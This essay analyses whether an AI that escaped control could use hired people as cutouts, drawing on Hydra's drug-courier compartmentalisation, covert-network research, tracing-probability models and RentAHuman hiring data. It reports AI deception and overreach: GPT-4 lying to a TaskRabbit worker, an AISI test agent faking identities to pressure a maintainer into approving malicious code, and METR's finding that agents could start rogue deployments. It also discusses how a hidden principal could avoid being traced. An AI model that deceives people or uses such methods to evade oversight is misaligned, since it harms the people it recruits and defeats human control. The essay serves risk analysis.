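# Could a rogue AI agent hide behind disposable human intermediaries?

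## The question and the Hydra courier system behind it

An AI system that escaped human control would still need people for physical work, such as collecting a parcel or installing a machine. Hydra was a Russian-language online drug market that ran from 2015 to April 2022. Its shops supplied customers through couriers who never met their employers, and replaced couriers who were arrested. Could an AI hide behind people in the same way, and where would investigators still find it?

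PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that works on its own to handle tasks for people. A *rogue AI agent* is one that pursues its own course outside the control of its developer, owner or user. Whether an agent is rogue depends on who controls it, not on whether it causes harm. An agent that cheats pensioners on a fraudster's instructions is not rogue, because the fraudster is still in charge and the police have an ordinary suspect.

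The *principal* is whoever directs an operation and wants to stay hidden, whether a person, a state or an AI. An *intermediary* is any person who carries out a task for a principal. A *cutout* is an intermediary positioned so that tracing the act leads to them and not to the principal. A taxi driver who delivers a parcel is an intermediary, but becomes a cutout only if someone has arranged the delivery so that an investigator who traces the parcel to the driver cannot trace it on to the sender. Whether this works depends largely on who is investigating, because a patrol officer may get no further than the driver, while a detective who has the sender's message logs may hardly be delayed.

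Accounts of Hydra often confuse the platform with the shops that sold on it. Hydra was a *platform* that hosted sellers, handled payment and settled disputes. The sellers were several thousand *shops*, each of which sold its own drugs and employed its own *couriers* (in Russian, kladmen) to hide packages around a city for buyers to collect. The hiding place is called a *dead drop*, an espionage term for a place where people can exchange goods without meeting.

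### One sale, step by step

*Breaking Klad* (Daly and Shortis, 2024) gives the fullest account of the work inside a shop. It is a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva. Daly, a journalist, and Shortis, a researcher of online drug markets, drew on interviews with couriers, operators, shop owners, lawyers and Russian reporters. Many of those interviews come from the markets that succeeded Hydra, chiefly Kraken, Mega and Blacksprut. Daly and Shortis judge that these markets use a similar model, and several of their interviewees had worked on Hydra earlier, but the details of roles and staffing below describe the system as it stood around 2024.

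Suppose a buyer wants a gram of mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant and one of the most popular products on these markets. Most of the work of supplying it is done before the buyer opens the site.

The shop's owner finds suppliers, pays the staff and controls the shop's Bitcoin wallets. The owner also pays the platform a licence fee, monthly rent and a commission on each sale. Some owners run everything themselves and others hire managers. The owner deals with suppliers and a few senior staff, often entirely online, and may know nothing about the people who hide the packages.

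The operators rank below the owner and work online, often from home. They answer customers, handle disputes and tell couriers where to find their stock. They are the best-connected people in the shop because they link the couriers, wholesalers and owner, communicating by message. One former operator, in his early twenties, got the job after being an active member of the shop's channel on the messaging app Telegram. He later ran the channel.

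Meanwhile a carrier has moved the drugs in bulk from a laboratory to a wholesaler, who stores them for the shop in one city. Wholesalers talk regularly to operators and carriers to keep up stock levels. Shops often fill this role by promoting one of their most trusted couriers, because a wholesaler looks after far more of the owner's property than a courier does. The wholesaler hides a larger quantity, called a *master stash*, in one place for a courier to retrieve. The operator tells the courier where it is, so the wholesaler and courier need never meet.

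The courier then divides the master stash into single purchases, hides each one separately, photographs the spot and uploads the pictures and directions to the shop. So far the courier has communicated only with an operator's account and collected the master stash from a hiding place. The courier does not know who the employer is or who the buyer will be, and in many cases there is no buyer yet. RAMP, the market that dominated the Russian trade before Hydra, had introduced hiding packages in advance and selling their locations afterwards, which separated courier and customer in time as well as in space.

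The buyer comes in only at this point, choosing a shop largely on its reviews and paying in Bitcoin. The platform holds the money in *escrow*, releasing it to the shop only once the buyer is satisfied. According to Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store*, people on Hydra were buying coordinates and instructions. In The Record's *What comes after Hydra, the darknet marketplace that changed everything?*, Niko Vorobyov, a Russian writer who had used the site, described how he and three companions received coordinates and photographs with crudely drawn arrows, then spent five or ten minutes digging around a tree. The buyer knows the name of a shop and the location of one package. If the package is missing, the buyer complains to the operator, who may go back to the courier for help.

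*Compartmentalisation* means dividing work so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Vorobyov considered it the whole point of the system. By his account, the customer did not know the courier, the courier did not know the boss, and the boss did not know the supplier. Schneier on Security's *The Evolution of Darknets* (2019), published while Hydra was operating, gives a broadly similar description. It divides the sellers of the time into layers for procurement, sales and distribution, whose members usually did not know who was above them and never met them.

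That last formulation is more careful, because it was mainly the people lower down who did not know those above them. A courier could not name the owner, but the shop could often name the courier, since applicants who could not pay a deposit had to send a photograph of their identity documents. Names were also not the only link between roles. Carriers, for example, are a weak link because they are upstream of everyone else in the distribution chain. Daly and Shortis note that police who arrest a carrier can take control of the carrier's drops and catch the staff who come to collect. A wholesaler can be caught this way without ever having learned the carrier's name.

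### How large it was

When German police closed Hydra, it had about 17 million customers and 19,000 vendor accounts, according to Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (SecureWorld, 2022). Daly and Shortis add that at least 4,500 shops were active and that more than US$5 billion in illicit cryptocurrency had passed through the platform since 2015. Seventeen million would be nearly 12 per cent of Russia's population, so the figure probably counts accounts rather than people, though Hydra also served other countries. The money is easier to measure because Bitcoin payments leave a public record. American officials put Hydra's receipts at about $5.2 billion and its share of all darknet market transactions in 2021 at 80 per cent (IRS, *U.S. and German law enforcement investigation leads to shutdown*, 2022).

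Researchers who copied the site's listings while it was running found a market of similar size. Soshnikov (2024), in *Association of Drugs for Sale on the Internet and Official Health Indicators*, recorded 3,045 sellers and 58,563 listings in 2019. He left out anything above five grams to exclude wholesale trade, so his totals understate the market. Goonetilleke, Knorre and Kuriksha, in *Hydra*, calculated that the platform covered at least 69 per cent of the Russian population. They also found dead-drop delivery expensive. Hydra's shops were larger than vendors on Western darknet markets, who can work alone or in small teams because they use the mail and do not have to pay a delivery workforce.

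The number of couriers is less certain. Daly and Shortis refer to tens of thousands of couriers and online staff. They also cite a study that found advertisements for more than 417,000 hidden packages across Russia in April 2020, and a former courier who made 10 to 15 drops a day. At that pace, fewer than 2,000 people working five days a week could have placed 417,000 packages in a month. Both figures could be right if most couriers worked part-time or lasted only a few weeks, or if the advertisements were a snapshot of stock that turned over quickly. The evidence on individual shops makes at least the short careers look likely.

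### One shop and its staff

The owner of a mid-sized shop told Daly and Shortis that he had 40 couriers in two provincial cities, three warehouses that packaged the drugs, three online operators, one mentor who trained new couriers, and one troubleshooter. The shop had started on Hydra, moved to Telegram and by 2024 was selling on Kraken. Its revenue was 80 to 90 million rubles a year, or roughly US$850,000 to US$960,000. He said he kept the business small to avoid attention and spent hardly any time managing it.

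He had little idea who his couriers were. He gathered from colleagues who dealt with them more closely that most were men in their twenties. When one vanished, he could not tell whether the man had overdosed, stolen the stock or gone to prison. Only one of those who had worked for him a year earlier remained.

This account comes from one anonymous drug seller, who has reasons to make his business sound effortless. Still, it is telling that he could not distinguish an arrest from a resignation. In most organisations an employee's arrest is an emergency because someone has to find out what the police have learned, but this shop treated it as a vacancy to fill. The mentor also makes sense, since a shop that loses almost all of its couriers within a year has to train new ones constantly.

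Other shops varied widely in size. One woman opened a shop on Hydra with about 100,000 rubles (US$1,000), an operator, a wholesaler, a chemist and six couriers. A man living in Geneva claimed to have 300 employees under a management team of 15, selling weapons as well as drugs on Kraken. He was still in business when he gave the interview, although three of his couriers and one chemist were under arrest.

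### Who went to prison

Couriers handled the drugs in public, so they took most of the risk. A Russian lawyer who defends people in drug cases told Daly and Shortis that most of the couriers he meets are between 18 and 25, while a criminologist put the range at 16 to 23. Couriers wanted money to pay off debts, leave home, fund a drug habit or buy a phone. The work paid well by local standards. One former courier, a student at the time, earned about 50,000 rubles (US$535) in a week, more than double the average wage.

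Couriers risked long prison sentences. Prosecutors often charge couriers and customers under article 228 of the Russian criminal code, which covers possession, storage and sale. Terms of five to ten years are common, and the maximum is 15. The law treats a single gram of amphetamine as a "large" amount that merits a much longer sentence, and a master stash can weigh 100 grams or more. Couriers are therefore most at risk of a long sentence on the way back from collecting stock, before they have hidden any of it. Daly and Shortis mention one courier whom police caught at 18 and who received 13 years, and another, serving seven years in Siberia, who had answered a recruitment advertisement he saw while buying drugs. Shops also hired enforcers to beat couriers they suspected of theft.

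National statistics are consistent with this, though they are older and cover more than couriers. Arseny Levinson, who runs a legal aid service for young people facing drug charges, found from Ministry of Justice data that more than half of those convicted of drug trafficking were aged 18 to 25. Courts jailed 3,605 teenagers for drug offences between 2013 and 2020. Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, drug offenders, including customers and dealers of every kind, made up a quarter of Russia's 467,000 prisoners. Later prison totals are a poor guide to sentencing because the army has taken so many convicts to the front.

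Owners fared very differently. One of them estimated that the police close five or six shops a year out of thousands, and added, "But the owners are almost never arrested." He has a stake in the matter, but Daly and Shortis also conclude that the trade's senior figures have so far evaded the law. One exception came in March 2023, when a court in Leningrad Oblast gave the organisers of a laboratory that had made three tonnes of a synthetic stimulant sentences of between 17 years and life. The police had found that network by accident, while looking for stolen cars.

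It is harder to say how much of the owners' safety came from the courier system. Compartmentalisation certainly helped, because a courier who wanted to give up the boss had no name to offer. But the interviewees also gave other reasons. Russian police work to quotas, which they can fill by arresting couriers. Many interviewees said that shops bribe officers, and the former operator recalled his own shop paying to free one of its most efficient couriers. The platforms' servers and key staff were probably outside Russia, where Russian police had few partners willing to help. Russian investigators also lacked the skills to go after anyone senior, and apparently had no instructions to do so. One lawyer knew an investigator in the interior ministry's cybercrime unit who had never been asked to help with a darknet drug case.

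A principal who copied Hydra's division of labour in a country with a better-equipped and more determined police force would still have couriers who knew little, but could not rely on investigators being indifferent. In Russia, owners often stayed free while their couriers went to prison. Because the police mostly made no serious attempt to work upwards from the couriers, we cannot tell from the Russian record how the owners would have fared against one.

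### Why the question arises for AI now

Until recently, anyone who wanted strangers to do physical work for a hidden purpose had to recruit them through slow and risky channels. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes how recruitment has become easier since the February 2026 launch of RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can hire people directly. The site grew to more than 11,000 job advertisements. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, one agent that was helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The delivery worker was an intermediary in the sense defined above, but not a cutout, because nobody was hiding and the agent was doing its assigned job.

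As of early December 2026, no AI agent has been publicly documented running human cutouts on its own initiative. The nearest event came to light in July 2026 at AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced AI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. If the trick had worked, a real person would have carried out a step of the agent's plan without knowing who was behind it. But the agent hired no one and was pursuing a task set by its testers, who had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some of its safeguards.

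Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined whether an agent inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could get as far as acting for itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. The companies could withdraw silently or redact what they had shared, and the models METR examined are no longer the newest. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

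## What it means for a principal to be insulated

A Hydra shop could lose a courier to the police and carry on trading, often with its owner in no more danger than before. *Insulation* is the degree to which losing an intermediary fails to expose or disable the principal. It may seem to come automatically with the use of a cutout. But the word "cutout" runs together four properties, and an intermediary can have some of them without the others:

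- Ignorance: the intermediary does not know who the principal is.
- Clean evidence: nothing the intermediary holds leads to the principal.
- Deniability: the principal can credibly deny the link.
- Disposability: the principal can easily lose and replace the intermediary.

Replacing an arrested intermediary keeps the operation running but does not hinder the investigation. Only the intermediary's ignorance of who the principal is, a lack of evidence leading to the principal, and the principal's ability to plausibly deny involvement can hinder it, and each can fail separately.

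### Cases that pull the four apart

A courier who knows nothing about the employer may still carry a phone full of their messages. A criminologist told Daly and Shortis that Russian police who stop a courier may look through the phone before searching for drugs. The phone may well hold photographs of hiding places and a conversation with the shop's operator. That conversation would show police the operator's messaging account, which is a *traceable point*, meaning a record, account, device or person from which an investigator can work towards the principal. Whether it leads any further depends on what records the messaging company keeps and whether the police can get them.

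Jonathan Logan's account of layered drug sellers, or "dropgangs", which Schneier on Security quoted in 2019, concludes that when police catch a distributor, the equivalent of a Hydra courier, there is "no trace to follow". Yet in the same account, distributors pay a deposit in cryptocurrency and report the locations of their packages by message, so each of them shares at least a payment and an account with the layer above. Logan gives good reasons to think that distributors don't know who is in that layer, but these don't show that the evidence distributors hold can't be traced to it.

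People can also know a great deal without having proof. The Provisional IRA, an Irish republican paramilitary group, tried to reorganise into separate cells in the 1970s. *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) reports that family and neighbourhood ties cut across the cells and made membership an open secret. But a neighbour's knowledge is of little use to a prosecutor unless the neighbour will testify or can point to something that confirms it.

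A subcontractor who hires others is a harder case. One shop operator told Daly and Shortis about helping hired enforcers find couriers who had repeatedly cheated the shop, partly by using the couriers' passport details. The operator claimed not to know what the enforcers then did, because "that was someone else's responsibility". This may help the operator deny the violence, but not the arrangement. The shop's owner is better insulated, because the operator stands between him and the enforcers. But the owner gets this distance by letting the operator learn more. The operator has dealt with both the owner's side and the enforcers, and could describe both to the police.

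Deniability also depends on who has to believe the denial. A government that sponsors sabotage may need only enough doubt to keep other governments from retaliating, whereas a shop owner may have to persuade a court. A rogue AI agent still running on a company's computers would first have to keep the company from realising that its own system had sent the messages.

A worker can be easy to replace and still have seen the payment account. The former operator whom his shop had recruited from its Telegram channel could presumably have been replaced from the same place. But he handled payments, and he secretly took a cut of Bitcoin transactions. He left unharmed after the shop accused him of scamming, and he would still remember whatever he had learned about its money. Frequent replacement may even weaken insulation, because it increases the number of former employees who know something about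 the shop.

### How covert networks arrange their contacts

Researchers who study covert networks usually treat people as points and the contacts between them as links. A network is *dense* if a large share of the possible links exist, and *centralised* if the links run mostly through a few people. Many researchers expect a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency, because each link makes coordination easier but also gives investigators another way to trace the group. A group that needs secrecy should therefore have few links and no obvious centre.

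The evidence on whether hiring strangers insulates a principal is mixed. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of the field, follows the sociologist Bonnie Erickson in defining a secret society as a lasting pattern of relationships that links people in secret activities. Erickson's 1981 study compared groups including the underground at Auschwitz and marijuana users in Cheltenham, England. Networks were centralised where a few people controlled recruitment, as at Auschwitz, but not where nobody did, as in Cheltenham. Erickson also argued that secret groups recruit mainly among people their members already trust. A principal who hires strangers through advertisements avoids the old friendships that undermined the IRA's cells. But if the same principal does all the hiring, Erickson's findings suggest that the network will form around that principal.

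Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) studied three price-fixing conspiracies among American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The case involved 40 companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse. According to openscienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, the turbine conspiracy, which required complicated decisions, was the most centralised. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies were more routine and ran in two tiers, with a buffer between the levels of command. This was the opposite of what economic theory recommended for lawful organisations, which was to decentralise complicated work and use a hierarchy for routine work. Baker and Faulkner argued that top executives have to take part and meet face to face to make complex decisions in secret. They also found that between 23 and 36 per cent of the possible links existed, and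 took this as evidence against the idea that covert networks are sparse.

They then looked at which participants courts had found guilty. Being central to a conspiracy raised the chance of a guilty verdict most, followed by belonging to one of the decentralised conspiracies, and then by being a top executive in the turbine conspiracy. This suggests that a buffer protects the people at the top only when the work is simple enough for them to stay out of it. Hiding drug packages is simple enough because each drop is much like the last, but a principal who directed people from a distance to rent a building and fit it out with machinery would have to exchange many more messages with them. Still, the price-fixers were executives at rival firms, not strangers hired for a task, so the comparison is loose.

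Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit (2007) thought that how a group balances efficiency and secrecy depends on how soon it needs results. They compared a drug-trafficking network with Valdis Krebs's map of the contacts among the September 11 attackers. Traffickers want a quick return on their money, so they accept more centralisation for the sake of efficiency. Terrorists can wait longer, so they give more weight to secrecy. Oliver points out that the argument rests on one case of each kind, and Crossley and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of group differ so clearly, since political groups also need money and sometimes have to act fast. The IRA, for example, robbed banks to raise money. If Morselli, Giguère and Petit are right, an AI agent that had to pay for its own computing every month would face the same pressure for quick returns as the traffickers, even if it could wait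 to achieve its longer-term aims.

A network's structure can also change under pressure. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, followed one group through intense police targeting and found that it decentralised. They suggest that this flexibility, which analysts usually count as resilience, may have contributed to a worse collapse under such close police attention.

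Crossley and colleagues found a similar shift among the British suffragettes, using a government file of 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people between 1906 and 1914. For most of that time the suffragettes broke the law to get arrested. In 1913 and 1914 they turned to arson and bombing and tried to avoid capture, and their network became less dense and less centralised, as the trade-off predicts. The study links people who appeared in court together, so its data show who got caught together but little about who gave the orders. But most of the money passed through the headquarters of the main suffragette organisation before going out to activists.

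### Where the principal should sit

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, used bargaining theory to find which connected network of a given size best balances secrecy and the flow of information. If all members are equally likely to be exposed, the best network is either a star, in which everyone is linked to one central person, or a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. The star is better when outsiders are likely to detect a link, because it has fewer links. Ten people need only 9 links to form a star but 45 to form a complete network. If a member's risk depends on their position, the best network is a ring with extra links, or a wheel.

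An operator who instructs 40 couriers is at the centre of a star network. Under Lindelauf and colleagues' assumptions, a star can be the best arrangement for the group, but only if the person at the centre is no more likely to be exposed than anyone else. That is hard to believe when every courier holds messages from the operator. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) is closer to a principal's problem, because the leader in its model chooses both the network and where to hide in it. No design does better than a cycle or a well-connected core with a periphery around it. In a cycle, everyone, including the leader, has only two contacts, but a message may have to pass through many people.

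Real principals cannot simply choose the shape of their network. Crossley and colleagues point out that decentralised networks are difficult to engineer, because nobody can coordinate the work without becoming central. An AI agent that briefed every worker itself would face the same difficulty. It might use a different name with each worker, so that none could see they were all dealing with the same agent, but every conversation would still run through one system.

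Mathematical work of this kind can also mislead readers who confuse survival with secrecy. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) finds that networks that balance secrecy against information hold together well when the authorities capture their best-connected members. This doesn't mean that the network's secrets are safe, because the captured members may still have a good deal to tell.

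### The risk from many small tasks

A simple model shows how insulation wears away with use. Suppose a principal commissions *n* tasks. Each has a probability *p* of being detected, and each detection has a probability *q* of giving investigators a lead upward that they can use. The chance that a given task produces a lead is then *pq*, and the chance that it does not is 1 − *pq*. If the tasks are independent of each other, the chance of no lead after all of them is

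(1 − *pq*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.02. One task in 100 is detected and one detection in 50 yields a lead, so one task in 5,000 exposes something about the principal. The chance of no lead is about 82 per cent after 1,000 tasks, 50 per cent after roughly 3,500 and 14 per cent after 10,000, even though the risk per task stays the same.

The revenue of the mid-sized shop whose owner spoke to Daly and Shortis, and the street prices they report, suggest that it sold about 50 one-gram packages a day, or more than 90,000 over the five years he had owned it. With the illustrative inputs, investigators would have had about 18 leads by then. For the shop to have had an even chance of producing none, *pq* would have to be about one in 130,000, roughly 26 times smaller than the illustrative inputs imply.

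Part of the gap must come from *p*, because at a detection rate of 1 per cent the shop would have lost a courier every other day. The rest may come from *q*. The owner was available for interview because he had survived, so he is a biased sample of one, but the earlier estimate that police close only five or six shops a year suggests he was not a rare exception. If Russian police had little interest in the owners, *q* would have been low however carelessly the shops behaved.

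*q* depends partly on the investigators, so a principal who has worked safely under one police force can't assume the same *q* under another. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) model this dependence formally in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*. In their model, sharing information widely makes an organisation more efficient but also more vulnerable. How vulnerable depends on the authorities' resources, strategy and methods of interrogation, and the organisation adapts its structure to them. Their earlier paper, *How to Organize Crime* (2006), showed that the same trade-off can produce either a hierarchy or a set of cells.

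Adding a layer of intermediaries may protect the owner less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose investigators must get from the courier to the operator and then from the operator to the owner, with a 2 per cent chance of success at each step. If every attempt to get past the operator is independent, the added layer raises the chance that no lead reaches the owner after 10,000 tasks from 14 per cent to 96 per cent. But a small organisation may use the same operator each time, and once investigators have found a way past that person, they can use it in every other case.

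### How one shared wallet or server links every task

A *hub* is a shared component, such as a server or wallet, on which many separate tasks depend. People can play a similar role. In an overview of criminal and terrorist networks, Crossley explains that a network built around a few central people can lose many of its other members at random and still hold together. But those central people are easy to find, because communication always leads back to them. Similarly, a wallet that pays 500 couriers keeps working if the police arrest any of them, but each courier has received a payment that links them to it.

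Sharing a hub means the tasks are no longer independent, but this doesn't always hurt the principal. Suppose *q* is the chance that investigators can trace the shared wallet, and that it is 2 per cent. If they can trace it, the first detected task exposes the principal; otherwise, no number of detections will. The chance of no lead is then about 98 per cent, whether there are 1,000 tasks or 10,000. On these numbers, the principal is better off with one large risk than with thousands of small independent ones.

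A principal that is insulated from any single arrest can still be exposed if investigators combine cases. Suppose one arrest reveals nothing useful, but any two show payments from the same wallet, which is enough to identify the wallet as the hub and begin tracing the principal. If each task has a 1% chance of detection (*p* = 0.01), the first 1,000 tasks will lead to about ten detections on average, and the chance of fewer than two is about one in 2,000.

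Investigators may also find the hub without arresting any workers, for instance through the company that hosts its server, as German police eventually did with Hydra's server. If there is a 30 per cent chance of that, the principal's chance of escaping notice is at most 70 per cent, however well the couriers perform. The table compares these cases using the same illustrative values of *p* and *q* wherever they apply.

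| Assumption | No lead after 1,000 tasks | No lead after 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every task is independent | 82% | 14% |
| The shared wallet is either traceable (2%) or not (98%) | 98% | 98% |
| Any two detected tasks expose the shared wallet | 0.05% | almost 0% |
| Tasks are independent, but investigators have a 30% chance of finding the hub by another route | 57% | 9% |

Finding a hub also exposes past tasks. If the tasks were independent, a lead from one would concern only that task. But a wallet's payment history or a server's logs may cover all 10,000 tasks, including those that nobody noticed at the time and those whose workers left long ago.

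How close a real case comes to the third row depends on whether anyone compares the evidence. The arrests of two couriers in different cities look like unrelated minor drug cases until someone notices that the same wallet paid them both. Similarly, if a hundred copies of an AI agent each dealt with a single worker but paid from one account, the workers would seem unconnected until someone noticed the shared account.

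## Whether an AI can recruit and direct people it never meets

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects. This requires that people accept work from an employer they cannot see, that software can hire and direct them, and that they do the work they are given. The evidence is strongest on whether people will accept such work and weakest on whether they will complete it.

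The idea of an AI recruiting people first drew wide attention in 2023, when testers had OpenAI's GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve one of the puzzles websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The testers did much of the practical work for the model, so the episode is now mainly of historical interest. Agents have since posted jobs, interviewed applicants and made offers without a person relaying their messages.

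### Who applies

The hiring site RentAHuman gained most of its profiles in its first months. In *RentAHuman*, a page by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users within two weeks of the February 2026 launch. The total was 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and the site's front page advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December.

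Many of these profiles may not belong to anyone. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, downloaded 500,000 profiles in February and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. A leak in March exposed 187,714 users' email addresses, according to PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*. Artificial Studio and PointGuard AI both sell AI products and had reason to dramatise the story. If their figures are roughly right, RentAHuman had between 100,000 and 200,000 real users that spring, which is still thousands of times the 40 couriers who worked for the mid-sized Hydra shop.

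Applications are better evidence than profiles, because applying takes some effort. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, two independent researchers, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, downloaded all 303 job listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, since a single listing could ask for hundreds of workers. The median listing had 29 applicants, and the most popular had 7,815. Even dubious jobs attracted applicants. A listing that paid $15 for opening new email and phone accounts received 87 applications, and one that offered $60 for help with the one-time passcodes that protect accounts from intruders received 79.

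Applicants usually could not tell whether a person or a program had posted a listing. RentAHuman's records described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, regardless of which it was. But everyone on the site had signed up to a service that advertises AI employers, so the idea of working for an AI cannot have put them off entirely.

The supply of workers is less global than the site's publicity suggests. The JURIST commentary is by an Iranian lawyer who signed up out of curiosity and was told during registration that paid tasks were not available in his country. He also found that the site pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which many people in poor or sanctioned countries cannot receive.

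### What software has posted

RentAHuman gives posters a different kind of identifier depending on how they post, so Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each of the 303 listings reached the site. People using a web browser posted 204. Another 52 came through the site's API, which lets other programs send it instructions, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The last two routes, which Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic, account for 99 listings, or 32.7 per cent.

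A person can post programmatic listings without an autonomous AI, either by writing a short script or by telling a chatbot to post a list of jobs. The minimum for listings that an agent thought of by itself is therefore zero. Listings that a program posts through a web browser would count as human, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 99 as a minimum for automated posting.

Several other patterns also suggested automation. Consecutive programmatic listings were typically four minutes apart, compared with 34 minutes for those from the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings under three different names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical. These patterns make it unlikely that someone typed each listing by hand, but they are equally consistent with a person giving a single instruction and an agent acting without one.

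Some listings told workers to send their results to a web address, apparently so that software could collect them. Mehta and Deshkumar see this as a closed loop with no human review. However, one address was a standard one that always refers to the computer that opens it, so a worker who used it would have reached their own machine and the poster would have received nothing. This is good evidence that the process was automated, but also that nobody had tested it. Other listings in the same group used addresses that could have worked.

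A few accounts looked more independent. One called "Cursor Agent", after a programming tool with a built-in AI assistant, posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the programmer noticing. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and attracted 31 applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a person behind such accounts. Die Zeit had a similar problem with Memeothy, a bot that had supposedly hired several people. According to Artificial Studio, three of them admitted that they had approached the bot first, on the social network X. Memeothy also took more than a week to reply to the newspaper, which suggests that a human was writing the replies.

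Two coders separately judged whether each listing was a security concern and, if so, what type of abuse it involved. They found six types:

| Type of abuse | Listings | Median pay offered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier with location data attached |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
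| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with one-time passcodes |

Most of the abusive listings paid less than $25 per worker. The study's summary gives $25 as the median price of such tasks, but that is the median for all listings, excluding two joke offers of about $1 million.

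The largest category is also the most loosely defined. Seven of its 12 listings were requests to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The coders also included a request to bring a cold drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. A request to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them is much more worrying. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent that divides the surveillance of one person into errands for several workers, none of whom sees the whole operation. This would be Hydra's compartmentalisation with software as the operator, but nobody has documented a case. The clearest abusers in the data were human fraudsters who used the site's tools to save time.

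The study's figures do not all agree:

- It gives the total number of applications as 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. The lower figure is the sum of the totals for the three routes, so the higher one is probably a typing error.
- The abuse table adds up to 35 listings, but the test of screening rules counts 51. Abuse therefore made up either 12 or 17 per cent of the site.
- Fourteen listings supposedly required someone to be at a particular place, which the study gives as 8.3 per cent of the total. But 8.3 per cent of 303 is 25.
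- The coders' agreement is too high for the number of disagreements. The study measures it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and reports 0.86 on whether a listing was a concern. But the coders disagreed on 24 listings, which would give a kappa of about 0.7 if they considered one listing in six a concern. That is still reasonable agreement.

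The number of on-site listings matters most here, because an AI would need people for physical work. On either count, more than nine in ten listings were for jobs people could do from anywhere.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse, using seven rules that checked a listing's wording, price and number of places. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the coders had judged abusive. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the result does not show how well they would work on new ones, but it does show that the abuse was blatant. RentAHuman apparently had no screening at the time, and listings that openly asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up. An agent that recruited there in February 2026 would have met little resistance, though the site would have kept a record of what it posted.

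### How much of it got done

Very few of the places on offer were filled, and the programmatic listings did worst:

| How the listing was posted | Listings | Applications | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 21,393 | 1.1% |
| API | 52 | 4,906 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 3,654 | 0.3% |

These rates understate the chance that an ordinary job found a worker, because a single listing with 500 places could lower the average. The site was also only two weeks old. But counting listings instead of places gives a similar result. Of the 303 listings, 168 were still open, 50 had been cancelled and only 37 were marked as completed. In 35 of those 37, the records showed that the poster had hired nobody.

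Mehta and Deshkumar also state that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, which is impossible if 168 were still open. The figure probably refers to places, since they attribute 194 of the 295 to nine listings. But 295 filled places would be 2.4 per cent of all places, three times the overall rate of 0.8 per cent they give elsewhere.

They suspect that some posters got applicants to do the work as part of the application and then closed the listing without paying. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted his application or paid him. If this was common, more work got done than the records show, but only work that takes a few seconds, since few people would deliver a parcel across a city before being hired.

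Every profile Helm downloaded showed zero bookings, according to Artificial Studio. The counter may include only people hired directly from their profiles, so it could miss those who answered a listing. Some people did get work. Futurism describes a man in Tokyo who stood at Shibuya Crossing with a sign announcing that an AI had hired him to hold it. Holding signs in public had become the site's usual job, which suggests that many of the people posting jobs were paying for publicity. RentAHuman's front page still gives the number of profiles but not the number of completed tasks.

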